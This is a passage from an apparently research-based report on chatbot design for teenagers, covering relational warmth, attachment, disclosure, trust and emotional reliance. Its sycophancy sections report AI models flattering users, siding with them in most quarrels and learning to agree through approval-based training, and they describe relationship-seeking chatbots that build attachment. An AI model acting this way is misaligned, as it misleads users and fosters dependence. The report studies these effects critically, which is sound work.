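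These results fit Epley's idea that people who lack company are more likely to find it in a machine, but they don't show that the relational style appeals mainly to troubled teenagers. An anxiety score of 51.3 is almost exactly average. The roughly 35 adolescents who preferred the transparent style were the unusual group, because they were less anxious than most. Preference accounted for only about 5% of the variation in anxiety and in family relationships. Most teenagers like a warm chatbot, so a company couldn't use that preference to identify the vulnerable ones.

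The study also can't show whether weak relationships lead teenagers to like relational chatbots or whether using such chatbots weakens their relationships. A more basic limitation is that the adolescents read someone else's conversation instead of having their own. They rated closeness, trust and helpfulness with a single question each, and the study didn't measure emotional reliance, meaning dependence on a system for comfort or company to a degree that impairs daily life or human relationships. The sample may also be unusual, since about 58% of these 11- to 15-year-olds had used a companion app, whereas Pew found that only 9% of American teenagers use Character.AI.

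The most important limitation for designers is that the two conversations differed in several ways at once. The relational one combined sympathy, praise, the word "I" and a promise to always be there. The transparent one avoided "I" and referred to the chatbot as "it", which would sound unnatural even in a formal email. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which element made the difference. They didn't test a chatbot that is kind and natural but doesn't claim to care, which is probably the version most companies would want to build.

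### What repeated conversations do to adults

Liking a chatbot at first is weak evidence of how talking to it every day will affect someone. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

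The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations, to control how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. Adding it made the model friendlier, more humorous and more likely to express emotions or claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Five versions of the chatbot covered this range.

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage had fallen to 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions reliably more helpful. The average difference in helpfulness was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

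Attachment showed a different pattern. Over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. This sadness grew mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, they felt less understood by the chatbot. Four weeks of conversation had no detectable benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between liking something and wanting it, which psychologists also see in addiction. The comparison with addiction may be too strong for a 6-point difference, since people can be a little sad when a pleasant month ends. But the trial gives companies a good reason not to choose a style by asking users which reply they prefer, because first impressions overstate how much people will like a relational chatbot later. Kim and colleagues also recorded first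 impressions, so the preferences they found might shrink with use too.

Enjoyment and attachment both peaked when models were moderately relationship-seeking. A company that reduces warmth from extreme to moderate as a compromise could therefore make its users more attached. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models had become more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model was already some way along the warm half of their scale.

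### Invented experiences and closeness

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues studied one part of relational language, the invented personal story. They asked German university students aged 18 to 35 to exchange answers with a stranger, using questions designed to make people feel close quickly. Some questions were small talk and others were personal, such as what the student valued most in a friendship. The stranger's answers came either from real students or from an AI model playing fictional students.

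When participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students after the personal questions, with average scores of 4.48 and 3.85 on a nine-point scale. After small talk, there was no reliable difference. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. This word choice may explain the AI's higher score, but the evidence is tentative because the answers came from only six real and six fictional students. Still, it suggests that a made-up past is an effective way to create closeness, and the chatbot that claims to have been through jealousy at the girl's age uses the same method.

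Both experiments included only adults and found that they respond to relational cues, so the adult version should also have a rule against invented memories. Teenagers may need stricter rules because they are searching for belonging, and because a habit of confiding in a chatbot may matter more while they are still learning how friendships work. Both reasons are plausible, but neither has direct experimental support.

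### Cues a company can turn down

The iRAISE participants treated human-sounding behaviour as a set of cues that a company can turn up or down one at a time. After the workshop, the research team sorted these into three families:

- anthropomorphic cues, which suggest that the system is a person, such as "I'm sad";
- interactional cues, which concern how it behaves in the conversation, for example whether it flatters the user or helps her think;
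- relational cues, which describe a bond between the system and the user, such as "only I understand you".

An earlier draft put supportive tone, agreement and flattery close together. The team separated them because a chatbot can be supportive without agreeing. For example, it can sympathise with the girl about her friend's jealousy and still ask whether she has been leaving the friend out. Neugnot-Cerioli leaves the detailed definitions and the scoring method to a separate publication on emotional reliance, so the families alone can help a reviewer organise a discussion but not score a chatbot.

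Participants agreed on several limits for under-18s besides the bans on romantic role-play and on discouraging a teenager from leaving. The system should not encourage over-reliance or present itself as the only one who understands. It should always make clear that it is not human, and it should not agree with everything the user says. When it knows little about a teenager's situation, it should answer cautiously.

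The participants did not agree on how much empathy a chatbot may express, or on whether it may write "I want to help". Taken literally, the phrase means that the chatbot has an intention, but most people would read it as politeness. Banning every such phrase may make a chatbot as stiff as the transparent one that Kim and colleagues tested. The participants also left open whether fictional characters may describe physical sensations, how the limits should vary with age, and whether those limits should cover general assistants that teenagers use privately.

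The two replies about the jealous friend were meant to show that risk can rise while the advice stays the same. In the groups' discussions, participants consistently judged the more intimate reply to be riskier. But the advice differed in one way, because only the plainer reply mentions a trusted adult. The more intimate reply has "Tell me what she said next and we'll plan what you send" instead. Part of the extra risk may therefore come from the missing mention of an adult rather than from the tone, and a company could restore it without making the reply colder. The participants were professionals, and no teenagers rated the replies.

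### OpenAI's rules on friendship, feelings and role-play

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced the company's first written principles for users under 18. Its guidance on relationships was mainly that the model should take extra care with romantic or sexualised role-play. The rules that came with ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 go further. Besides the bans on romantic language and on claiming feelings, they bar the model from suggesting that it is conscious or encouraging teenagers to depend on it emotionally. According to The Next Web, Lauren Jonas added that it shouldn't call itself a friend. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Ortutay that the company had identified the "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to develop a relationship with the model.

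The rule against implying feelings has the best support. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a set of behaviours that included simulated emotion increased attachment, though they didn't test simulated emotion separately. Users also lose little under this rule, because a chatbot can take a problem seriously without claiming to be hurt by it. The ban on romantic language matches what the iRAISE participants agreed.

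Nobody has tested what happens when a chatbot calls itself a friend. A rule against doing so is sensible, but a chatbot could easily follow it and still ask about a girl's day, take her side in every quarrel and tell her that it looks forward to hearing more. A reviewer therefore has to check whole conversations for friend-like behaviour as well as for forbidden words.

OpenAI's aims for adults are similar. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by OpenAI staff, describes a default personality that is warm and helpful but doesn't try to form emotional bonds. It rules out a fictional backstory, romantic interests and "fears" of "death", which it says would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion. The experiments above found effects in adults, so it makes sense to apply this part of the policy to everyone.

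The teenage version seems to conflict with these rules by letting users choose a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Torney and Radesky, who point out this feature in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, argue that a warm, personalised voice may affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model says about itself.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues doesn't settle this, because the warmer versions also claimed to have feelings and experiences, which ChatGPT for Teens is not supposed to do. But if users control the warmth setting, the teenagers who most want company will probably turn it highest. OpenAI could fix the warmth at one level for under-18s while it runs a trial, a precaution that would take little effort and be easy to reverse.

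Role-play is harder to regulate because fictional characters have feelings. A pupil studying the First World War might ask ChatGPT to play a soldier in a trench, and the exercise would be pointless if the soldier couldn't say he was cold and frightened. Some users in the Reddit posts valued role-play for rehearsing difficult conversations, while others described characters that became romantic or sexual against the users' wishes.

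A workable rule is to let a character have feelings about events in its own story but not about the user. A fictional soldier may miss his brother, but he may not tell a 14-year-old user that she is the only one who understands him. If she starts writing about her own life, the model should drop the character and answer as an assistant.

### Whether warmth helps isolated teenagers

The main argument for warmth is that a teenager with nobody to talk to may confide only in something that seems to care. If a boy types that everyone at school hates him and gets back a paragraph about what research shows, he may close the app and tell no one. Many parents who chose the relational style for their child seem to have reasoned this way. According to Kim and colleagues, they favoured it especially when they imagined young people who felt lonely, anxious or judged. Namvarpour and colleagues also found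 users who described comfort and recognition, as well as users who described harm.

Some evidence suggests that relational language makes people more open, but the effect seems small. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, it raised adults' comfort with sharing personal information by about 2.5 points out of 100. Their average comfort across all versions of the chatbot, including the cold ones, was 68. So most of these adults would tell a chatbot something personal even if it didn't act like a friend. Isolated teenagers may be different, and nobody has run the same trial with them.

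How much a teenager gains from confiding in a chatbot also depends on what they do next. Suppose a warmer style leads 50 more of 1,000 lonely teenagers to mention that someone is bullying them, and the chatbot persuades ten of them to tell an adult, so ten more get help. If the same warmth leads more than ten others, who would have told an adult anyway, to confide only in the chatbot, fewer teenagers get help overall. No study has measured either effect.

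Radesky and colleagues suggest that rapport should serve a specific goal, such as effective tutoring or therapy, and should never build attachment for its own sake. By this standard, "That sounds really lonely. Has it been like this for long?" is acceptable, because it acknowledges the boy's problem and helps him describe it. "I'll always be here for you" does nothing to solve the problem and gives him a reason to return to the chatbot instead of finding someone at school.

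Radesky and colleagues would probably be stricter than this, since they also object to "I can tell you're sad". Their worry is reasonable, but a chatbot that can't acknowledge sadness might lose the teenagers who most need to be directed towards other people. Until someone tests the alternatives, the better default for under-18s is to allow sympathy about the situation and leave out claims about the system's feelings, past or loyalty. This is a judgement that assumes sympathy provides most of the benefit. If a trial found that lonely teenagers sought help more often when a chatbot also wrote that it cared, the default would need to change.

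### Telling teenagers that it is an AI

Many safeguards rely on reminding users that they are talking to a machine, and some evidence suggests that this reduces closeness. In their second experiment, Kleinert and colleagues told some students that their partner was an AI and others that it was human, regardless of which it was. Closeness at the end averaged 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human one, and students who believed they were writing to an AI wrote shorter answers. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments in which being open about a robot's lack of human psychology made children trust it less and feel less close to it.

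But the label didn't stop students from growing closer to their partner. Closeness rose by about 1.0 points when they thought the partner was an AI and 1.2 points when they thought it was human. They saw the label only once, before a conversation of about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show what a reminder does after months of daily use. By then a teenager has long known that the system is an AI. The Reddit users who felt guilty or bereaved knew it too, so a reminder would have told them nothing new.

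A reminder could also do harm at the wrong moment. If a boy writes that nobody would notice if he disappeared, and the first thing he reads is that he is talking to a program with no feelings, he may take it as confirmation. If a reminder appears every few minutes, teenagers may just swipe it away. Neither these risks nor the benefits of frequent reminders have been tested, so they don't give a company a good reason to choose a particular interval.

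Jonas said that the reminders in ChatGPT for Teens will also stress that nobody has to answer ChatGPT straight away. This may be the more useful part of the reminders, because it addresses the sense of obligation that Namvarpour and colleagues found, which doesn't go away when teenagers know the facts about AI.

A company can state clearly at the start that the system is an AI, keep a label on the screen, and otherwise raise the subject only when a teenager's words call for it. If a girl asks at midnight whether the chatbot will be lonely when she goes to bed, it can reply, "No, I'm an AI, so I don't get lonely. You don't need to stay up for me." If a boy writes about disappearing, the system should first respond to what he said and ask whether he is safe. It should also tell him that it can't come and help, since that is a reason to bring in someone who can.

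## Helping teenagers judge what to believe

Knowing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't help a teenager decide whether to believe it. A 14-year-old might ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache, and then whether a friend has treated her badly. She has to trust the chatbot's facts to rely on the first answer, but for the second she probably also has to trust its goodwill, meaning that she believes it wants what is good for her. Some features of a chatbot raise trust in its goodwill without making its answers more accurate.

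### How children choose whom to believe

Developmental psychologists such as Paul Harris and Melissa Koenig have studied trust mostly in young children. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic experiment, in which a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. When the two then name something unfamiliar, children from about age four tend to believe the person who was right before. Psychologists call this selective trust, and *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* cites evidence of it in children as young as three.

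Children also use weaker clues. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers who knew nothing else about two speakers sided with the more confident one on 59% of trials (guessing would give 50%). When they had already heard the confident speaker make mistakes, they sided with that speaker on about 40%. In *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, children preferred to learn from people who had made informative statements the children couldn't check, rather than from people whose statements were true but uninformative. Preschoolers also respond to a speaker's looks and group membership, according to *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*.

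These tasks measured which person a small child believed, and none involved a teenager or a chatbot. If confidence and informativeness have similar effects on older users, chatbots will seem trustworthy, because they answer almost everything fluently and at length. Seeing a chatbot's mistakes would correct that impression, but teenagers may never notice them. The children in the classic experiment already knew the names of the familiar objects, so they could tell when a speaker was wrong. A teenager usually asks a chatbot about something she doesn't know.

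The psychoanalyst Peter Fonagy and his colleagues study epistemic trust, the willingness to accept what a source says as true and relevant to oneself. They argue that people become more willing to learn from someone who seems to understand how they see things. If this applies to chatbots, a teenager whose feelings a chatbot describes accurately may also become more likely to believe what it says about other subjects, such as ibuprofen. The theory comes mainly from work on attachment and psychotherapy, and none of the studies below tests this prediction in teenagers.

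### Ignoring bad advice

Moses-Payne, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice*, tested 107 London pupils aged 8 to 9, 12 to 13 and 16 to 17. The pupils saw a crowd of aliens in two colours for three quarters of a second, decided which colour was more common and rated how sure they were. On half the trials, a "space advisor" then gave an answer, and the pupils could change theirs.

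The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each pupil was right about 70% of the time, and the advisor was also right 70% of the time. When they disagreed, each was equally likely to be right, so the pupils could only go by how confident they had felt. The youngest followed the advisor about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The adolescents were better at keeping correct answers and giving up wrong ones, apparently because their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The 12- and 13-year-olds did this as well as the 16- and 17-year-olds.

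The scores were noisy, since each pupil would have received only about eight helpful corrections and eight misleading ones. In a direct comparison of the oldest and youngest groups, the difference in resisting false advice wasn't statistically clear. The instructions also described the advisor as "only human".

The experiment included no adults, but Moses-Payne and colleagues cite earlier learning tasks in which adolescents ignored false advice about as well as adults, and sometimes better. They suspect that adolescents did well partly because they tried more of the options. Trying options would help less with a chatbot's advice, since a teenager can't safely test several doses of a painkiller. She also has no first impression to fall back on, whereas the pupils had one from seeing the aliens.

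### Teenagers' trust in AI

For *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Piombo, La Grutta and colleagues (2025) gave online questionnaires to 170 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 175 parents in southern Italy. About 15% of the adolescents often or very often thought that AI could give better advice than their family, compared with 4% of the parents. The figures don't support the researchers' claim that adolescents also trusted the accuracy of AI's information more than parents did. About 48% of adolescents never or rarely believed that the information was accurate, compared with 37% of parents, and about 21% of each group believed it often or very often.

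So these adolescents seem to have trusted AI's advice more than their parents did, but not its facts. The difference in trust in advice is hard to interpret. A teenager who compares AI with her family is mostly thinking of her parents, while a parent is thinking of a spouse and children. Some teenagers may also be right that AI gives better advice than they get at home. In a small analysis of 47 parent–adolescent pairs, the group that trusted AI's advice more also reported less support from their families.

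Teenagers' trust in a chatbot can be useful when its advice is good. In *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot*, Charles, Sauer and colleagues (2026) asked 224 students at one Australian school, with an average age of 16.8, to try two chatbots that gave prewritten answers about dangers such as cyberbullying. With each chatbot, 63% were willing to click on its links to support services, and these students tended to trust it more than the others did. If trust scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student who was willing to click would have about a 70% chance of trusting the chatbot more than a randomly chosen student who wasn't.

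The students were working through a scenario, though, and may behave differently when they are in trouble. The trust score also combined accuracy with ease of use and feelings of security, so the survey can't show which kind of trust was associated with clicking. It also can't show that trust made anyone click.

The idea that teenagers overtrust AI more than adults do is therefore still an assumption. To test it, researchers would have to give both groups true and false answers from the same chatbot and count how many of each they accept, which none of these studies did. Nagata and colleagues write only that adolescents "may be more likely" to accept AI's information uncritically. This is plausible, since a 14-year-old has less background knowledge to check an answer against, but the earlier experiments on false advice give it little support. Until someone runs the comparison, every version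 of a product should have protections against false or flattering answers.

### What raises trust without improving the answer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of trust in adults. The performance trust scale covers qualities such as being capable and dependable, and the moral trust scale covers qualities such as being genuine and having goodwill. In one experiment, 800 Americans talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past, and it either took their side or opposed them. Those it agreed with rated it 8% higher on performance trust and 9% higher on moral trust, although agreeing required no extra knowledge.

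In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot's sycophancy improved people's impression of its support but not of its information. In the experiment, 391 American adults discussed a personal problem with a randomly assigned chatbot, either sycophantic or neutral. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.54 standard deviations higher for understanding and care, and 0.73 higher for making them feel valued. The difference for practical advice and new perspectives was 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance.

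A personal tone seems to affect trust less than agreement does. The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study trusted the relational chatbot slightly more, though both versions gave similar advice. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a friendly style had at most a small effect on moral trust. But Ibrahim and two of her co-authors reported in Nature in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, so a company that makes its chatbot friendlier should retest its factual accuracy. The evidence on fluency is indirect and comes from the preschoolers who took informative talk as a sign of knowledge.

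### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Companies train chatbots partly by asking people to compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the company adjusts the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to write such answers.

Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, and people choose the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the training works perfectly, the odds that the chatbot writes the agreeable answer are multiplied by:

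*1.5^(1/β)*

Here *β* sets how strongly the training keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. If *β* is 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A chatbot that used to agree half the time would then agree about 98% of the time. Real training is more complicated, and a company can counteract the effect by asking raters to reward justified disagreement.

People seem to prefer sycophantic chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 adults try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

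But the preference has limits. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that adults considered a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when its instructions made it more sycophantic than usual. They also compared 102 other models and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing.

AI models may already agree with users too often. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Reddit users can misjudge a conflict, and the researchers tested the models in 2025, so newer ones may do better.

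### What agreement does in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on interpersonal conflict with 2,405 American adults in total, whose average age was 38. In the experiment that used real quarrels, participants exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot. Afterwards, they rated how right they thought they were on a seven-point scale, and those the chatbot had agreed with scored about 1 point higher than those it had opposed. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

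In the other two experiments, participants imagined a conflict with someone and wrote that person a message. Half of those who had read an answer that agreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read one that disagreed. Whether people thought the answer came from an AI or a human made no reliable difference to their judgements. Labelling a system as AI is therefore unlikely to protect teenagers from flattery.

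The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from agreement, because no group used a neutral chatbot. An earlier draft by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), under the same title, gives the chatbot's hidden instructions. One version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite. Contradiction may have made people humbler while agreement left them much as they were.

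Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a further experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that a good part of the earlier effect came from contradiction, though the two teams measured somewhat different outcomes.

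Small effects did appear with repeated use. In a three-week trial with 1,364 adults, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group didn't spend less time with other people, and they were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that sycophantic advice can make people less extreme. They gave 1,500 adults decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. An ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but didn't reverse it.

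This is probably because the chatbot also gave people useful information, which it can easily do about an investment. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account, so it can add much less. The adults who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their first leaning, perhaps because they had learned to discount flattery. Teenagers who are new to chatbots may not have learned this, but the experiment didn't include any.

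### Whether teenagers need disagreement to learn

Hofmans and van den Bos (2022), in *Social learning across adolescence*, describe how people learn from surprise. People expect something from an action, see what happens, and adjust their expectation by part of the difference:

*new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)*

The learning rate, *α*, is the share of the surprise that a person uses to update their expectation. Suppose the 14-year-old teases Maya about her stammer in a group chat and expects Maya's amusement to be 8 out of 10, but it is only 2. If *α* is 0.5, the girl now expects 5 for such a joke. She also cares about Maya's reaction because she could lose her as a friend. Hofmans and van den Bos distinguish this kind of influence, adapting to other people in order to belong, from learning facts from them.

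Neugnot-Cerioli applies the idea of learning from surprise to AI. She argues that disagreement and embarrassment among friends help teenagers revise their beliefs and repair relationships, so a chatbot that always agrees could deprive them of practice at both. The research on learning from surprise is solid, and the tests on Reddit posts show that models often agree too readily. But the claim that teenagers who use such chatbots learn less from their friends is untested.

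An agreeable chatbot might even increase the surprise. If it tells the girl that everyone will love the joke, Maya's reaction will be further from what she expected. Agreement would do harm if it led her to avoid Maya or made her so confident that she dismissed the reaction. With an *α* of 0.2, she would still expect the next joke to score 6.8. The adults in the three-week trial saw other people as much as before, which is mildly reassuring, but a teenager with few friends could be affected differently.

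### One quarrel, three answers

The next day Maya sits somewhere else at lunch. The girl tells a chatbot that Maya is ignoring her "over one joke", leaves out what the joke was about, and asks whether to block Maya.

A sycophantic chatbot might tell her that she did nothing wrong and that a real friend wouldn't freeze her out. This would comfort her, but the chatbot has no basis for saying it, and she may lose a friend she could have kept by apologising.

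A chatbot that contradicts her might say that she hurt Maya and owes her an apology. That would be correct, but it would be a guess, because a girl whose joke was harmless and whose friend had been excluding her for weeks could send the same message. Contradiction made the adults in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues more willing to apologise, which is only an improvement if they were at fault. An unfounded accusation may also lead a teenager to close the app.

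The third option is to acknowledge the hurt and ask for the missing details: "It's horrible when a friend suddenly sits somewhere else. I've only heard your side, so I can't tell who's right. What was the joke about, and how might it have sounded to Maya?" If the girl mentions the stammer, the chatbot can say plainly that this is probably why Maya is upset and help her apologise. If the joke was about a television programme, the chatbot can suggest asking Maya what is wrong before blocking her.

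This answer has some indirect support. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of how they reduce users' willingness to apologise. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the number of questions a chatbot asked was unrelated to how far people moved from their first leaning. The question therefore has to bring out something new, and the chatbot has to use it. Nobody has compared how teenagers respond to the three answers.

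If the girl writes that Maya hits or threatens her, the chatbot should help her to stay safe and to tell an adult, instead of asking her to imagine Maya's feelings.

### Stating uncertainty, naming sources and disagreeing

A chatbot should word each claim as confidently as the evidence for it warrants. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help a teenager tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears under both. If she asks about ibuprofen, the answer can be firm that she shouldn't exceed the dose on the packet. It can then explain that whether the drug is suitable for her depends on information the chatbot doesn't have, such as whether she has asthma. The chatbot should leave out doubts that wouldn't change what she does, because otherwise she will learn to skip all of them.

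When nothing is urgent, the chatbot can also ask what she thinks, and how sure she is, before it answers. The pupils in the alien experiment made up their minds before they heard any advice, so they had something to compare it with. No one has tested whether deciding first helps when the advice comes from a chatbot.

Sources let a teenager judge the information instead of the chatbot's manner. The chatbot should name a source she can open, say which claim it supports, and never cite a page it hasn't retrieved. Sources matter more for health than for homework, where a teacher may catch the mistake. For the headache, the best source may be the leaflet in the packet or a pharmacist. For the quarrel, the chatbot has only the girl's own account, and it should tell her so. A citation can make an answer look more reliable to people who never read the source, so a company should test whether links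 help users notice errors.

The model should disagree with a teenager when the facts it has support disagreement, and ask her for any facts it is missing. It should challenge her claim or plan, explain why, and leave the decision to her unless someone is in danger. If she objects, it should change its answer when she offers a new fact or a better argument, but not because she repeats herself or gets annoyed.

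A company can test a model for sycophancy by giving it the same quarrel twice, once as the girl would tell it and once as Maya would. If the model sides with the user both times, it is being sycophantic.

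## Supporting everyday distress without creating reliance

Sometimes a teenager who writes to a chatbot mainly wants to feel better. Suppose a 15-year-old boy loses his place during a class presentation and hears people laugh. Late that night he can't stop thinking about it, and he has to present again in three days. He asks a chatbot whether everyone thinks he is stupid. He isn't in danger, and a few kind sentences would probably help. But if the chatbot is good at calming him down, he may start turning to it whenever he feels bad, so often that it interferes with his sleep or his friendships.

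### How teenagers learn to manage their feelings

Emotion regulation is how people change which emotions they have, how strong those emotions are and how long they last. The boy could reappraise what happened, which means thinking about it differently, for instance by remembering how quickly he forgot other people's mistakes. He could distract himself with a game. He could avoid the problem by staying home on Friday, but he would then be just as afraid of the next presentation. Or he could go to his parents or a friend for help.

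Young children mostly depend on other people to help them manage their emotions, while adults manage better by themselves. According to the review *Positive and Negative Emotion Regulation in Adolescence*, adolescents rely less on their parents, but their own strategies don't yet work very well. So many teenagers have partly given up their parents' help before they have a good replacement, and a chatbot is easy to try.

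Emotion regulation also seems to develop unevenly through these years. *Emotion regulation from early adolescence to emerging adulthood and middle adulthood* (Zimmermann and Iwanski, 2014) examined how people aged 11 to 50 use seven strategies for managing sadness, fear and anger. Helpful strategies generally became more common with age, but for sadness and anger, 15-year-olds reported using them less than 11-year-olds did, and 19-year-olds reported using them more than either group. People in middle adolescence had the smallest range of strategies.

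This dip is plausible but not well established. Zimmermann and Iwanski compared different people at each age and relied on self-reports. Gullone and colleagues followed younger and middle adolescents for two years and found that the participants hid their feelings less over time and reappraised situations about as much as before. A company shouldn't base an age band on the dip, but it can reasonably assume that an upset 15-year-old may not think of many ways to cope.

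Teenagers can use a good strategy for managing emotions when someone suggests one. In *The regulation of emotions in adolescents*, Theurel and Gentaz (2018) showed unpleasant pictures to fifty 14-year-olds and asked them to respond naturally, distract themselves or reappraise what they saw. Reappraisal reduced fear more than distraction did, and the two worked about equally well for other emotions. Being laughed at is harder to reappraise than a picture, but the experiment gives designers some reason to have an AI suggest reappraisal to a teenager who is afraid of it happening.

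### Why an always available listener might keep a worry going

Abstract thinking helps teenagers plan, but it also gives them more to worry about. In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's panel discussion *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection* (2026), the clinical psychologist Nick Allen gave the example of reputation, which adolescents become able to hold in mind, value and ruminate about.

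Talking to a friend doesn't always relieve distress. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination for repeatedly discussing a problem with someone else while dwelling on the bad feelings. She surveyed 608 American pupils between third and ninth grade, roughly ages 8 to 15. Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Rose and two colleagues later followed 813 pupils of the same ages for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more grew closer to their friends but also became more depressed and anxious, while boys only grew closer. Girls with more symptoms also went on to co-ruminate more, so each seems to increase the other.

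Reassurance-seeking is a related habit, in which someone keeps asking whether they are loved, safe or, in this boy's case, not stupid, after others have answered. Psychologists have linked it to depression, and therapists who treat anxiety know it well. The answer brings relief, but the doubt comes back and the person asks again. Because asking helps for a while, they don't find out that the doubt would have faded without an answer.

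A chatbot that is always available might feed both co-rumination and reassurance-seeking. A friend gets bored or goes to bed, and a mother eventually says that she has already answered that question. A chatbot will keep answering, and if a teenager wants to go over who laughed and why, it will probably go along. This is an inference from research on friends, since none of the studies in this section measured either habit between teenagers and chatbots. Nagata and colleagues describe the closest study, in which socially anxious adults aged 18 to 59 were lonelier and ruminated more, and this was associated with problematic use of conversational AI.

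The inference could also be wrong. Two friends who co-ruminate may each make the other gloomier, whereas a chatbot has no troubles of its own to add. A company can also train a chatbot, unlike a friend, to move a conversation on.

### What teenagers gain and what they may miss

Displacement means that teenagers spend time with the system, or confide in it, instead of people. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and her colleagues discussed it in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health in 2026, and the university's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* summarises their argument. They worry that a teenager who takes a difficult conversation to a chatbot loses the chance to practise it with a friend, parent or partner, and that someone used to instant and constant approval will come to expect it from people.

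Ha knows how teenagers practise because she has filmed young couples talking about jealousy. On the panel, she said that some dismiss it, some accuse each other, and some admit to it and talk. She said they gradually develop responses that they keep for life, and that unresolved conflict predicts later depression and loneliness. This makes the worry about displacement reasonable, but the Lancet article only warns of a risk and doesn't measure what happens to teenagers who use chatbots. Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their partners for an 18-month study of their digital interactions.

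Ha and her colleagues also describe benefits, particularly for teenagers who are disabled, live in rural areas, belong to sexual minorities or can't get counselling. For *Young People's AI Use for Social and Emotional Purposes*, Figueroa, Lara Lombarde and colleagues (2026) interviewed 48 Americans aged 14 to 22, who valued AI's privacy, accessibility and directness. Many turned to it when no friend or adult was available. But they also worried about becoming dependent on it, and most kept this use secret from parents, friends and teachers.

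Teenagers also rehearse difficult conversations with chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites the Common Sense Media survey on AI companions, in which 18% of teenagers used them to practise social interactions. This practice doesn't displace human contact if the teenager goes on to have the real conversation.

Whether a chatbot conversation does harm therefore depends partly on what it replaces. Suppose the boy has ten bad evenings a month. Without a chatbot, he would lie awake alone on six of them and text a friend on the other four. If he talks to a chatbot instead on all ten, he loses four conversations with a friend. If the chatbot helps him on the six and encourages him to text his friend on the other four, he loses none. The number of minutes he spends in the app isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

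Alison Lee, another member of the panel, found in a survey that young people's problems with AI were linked less to how many friends and supportive adults they had than to whether they felt able to be open with them. She had expected the most isolated to have the most problems. Those who felt like a burden or didn't know how to ask for help were more likely to become attached to AI and use it in place of people. The survey can't show which came first, but it suggests that telling a teenager to "talk to someone you trust" may not be enough, because they may have such a person and not know how to begin.

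### Whether using a chatbot causes harm

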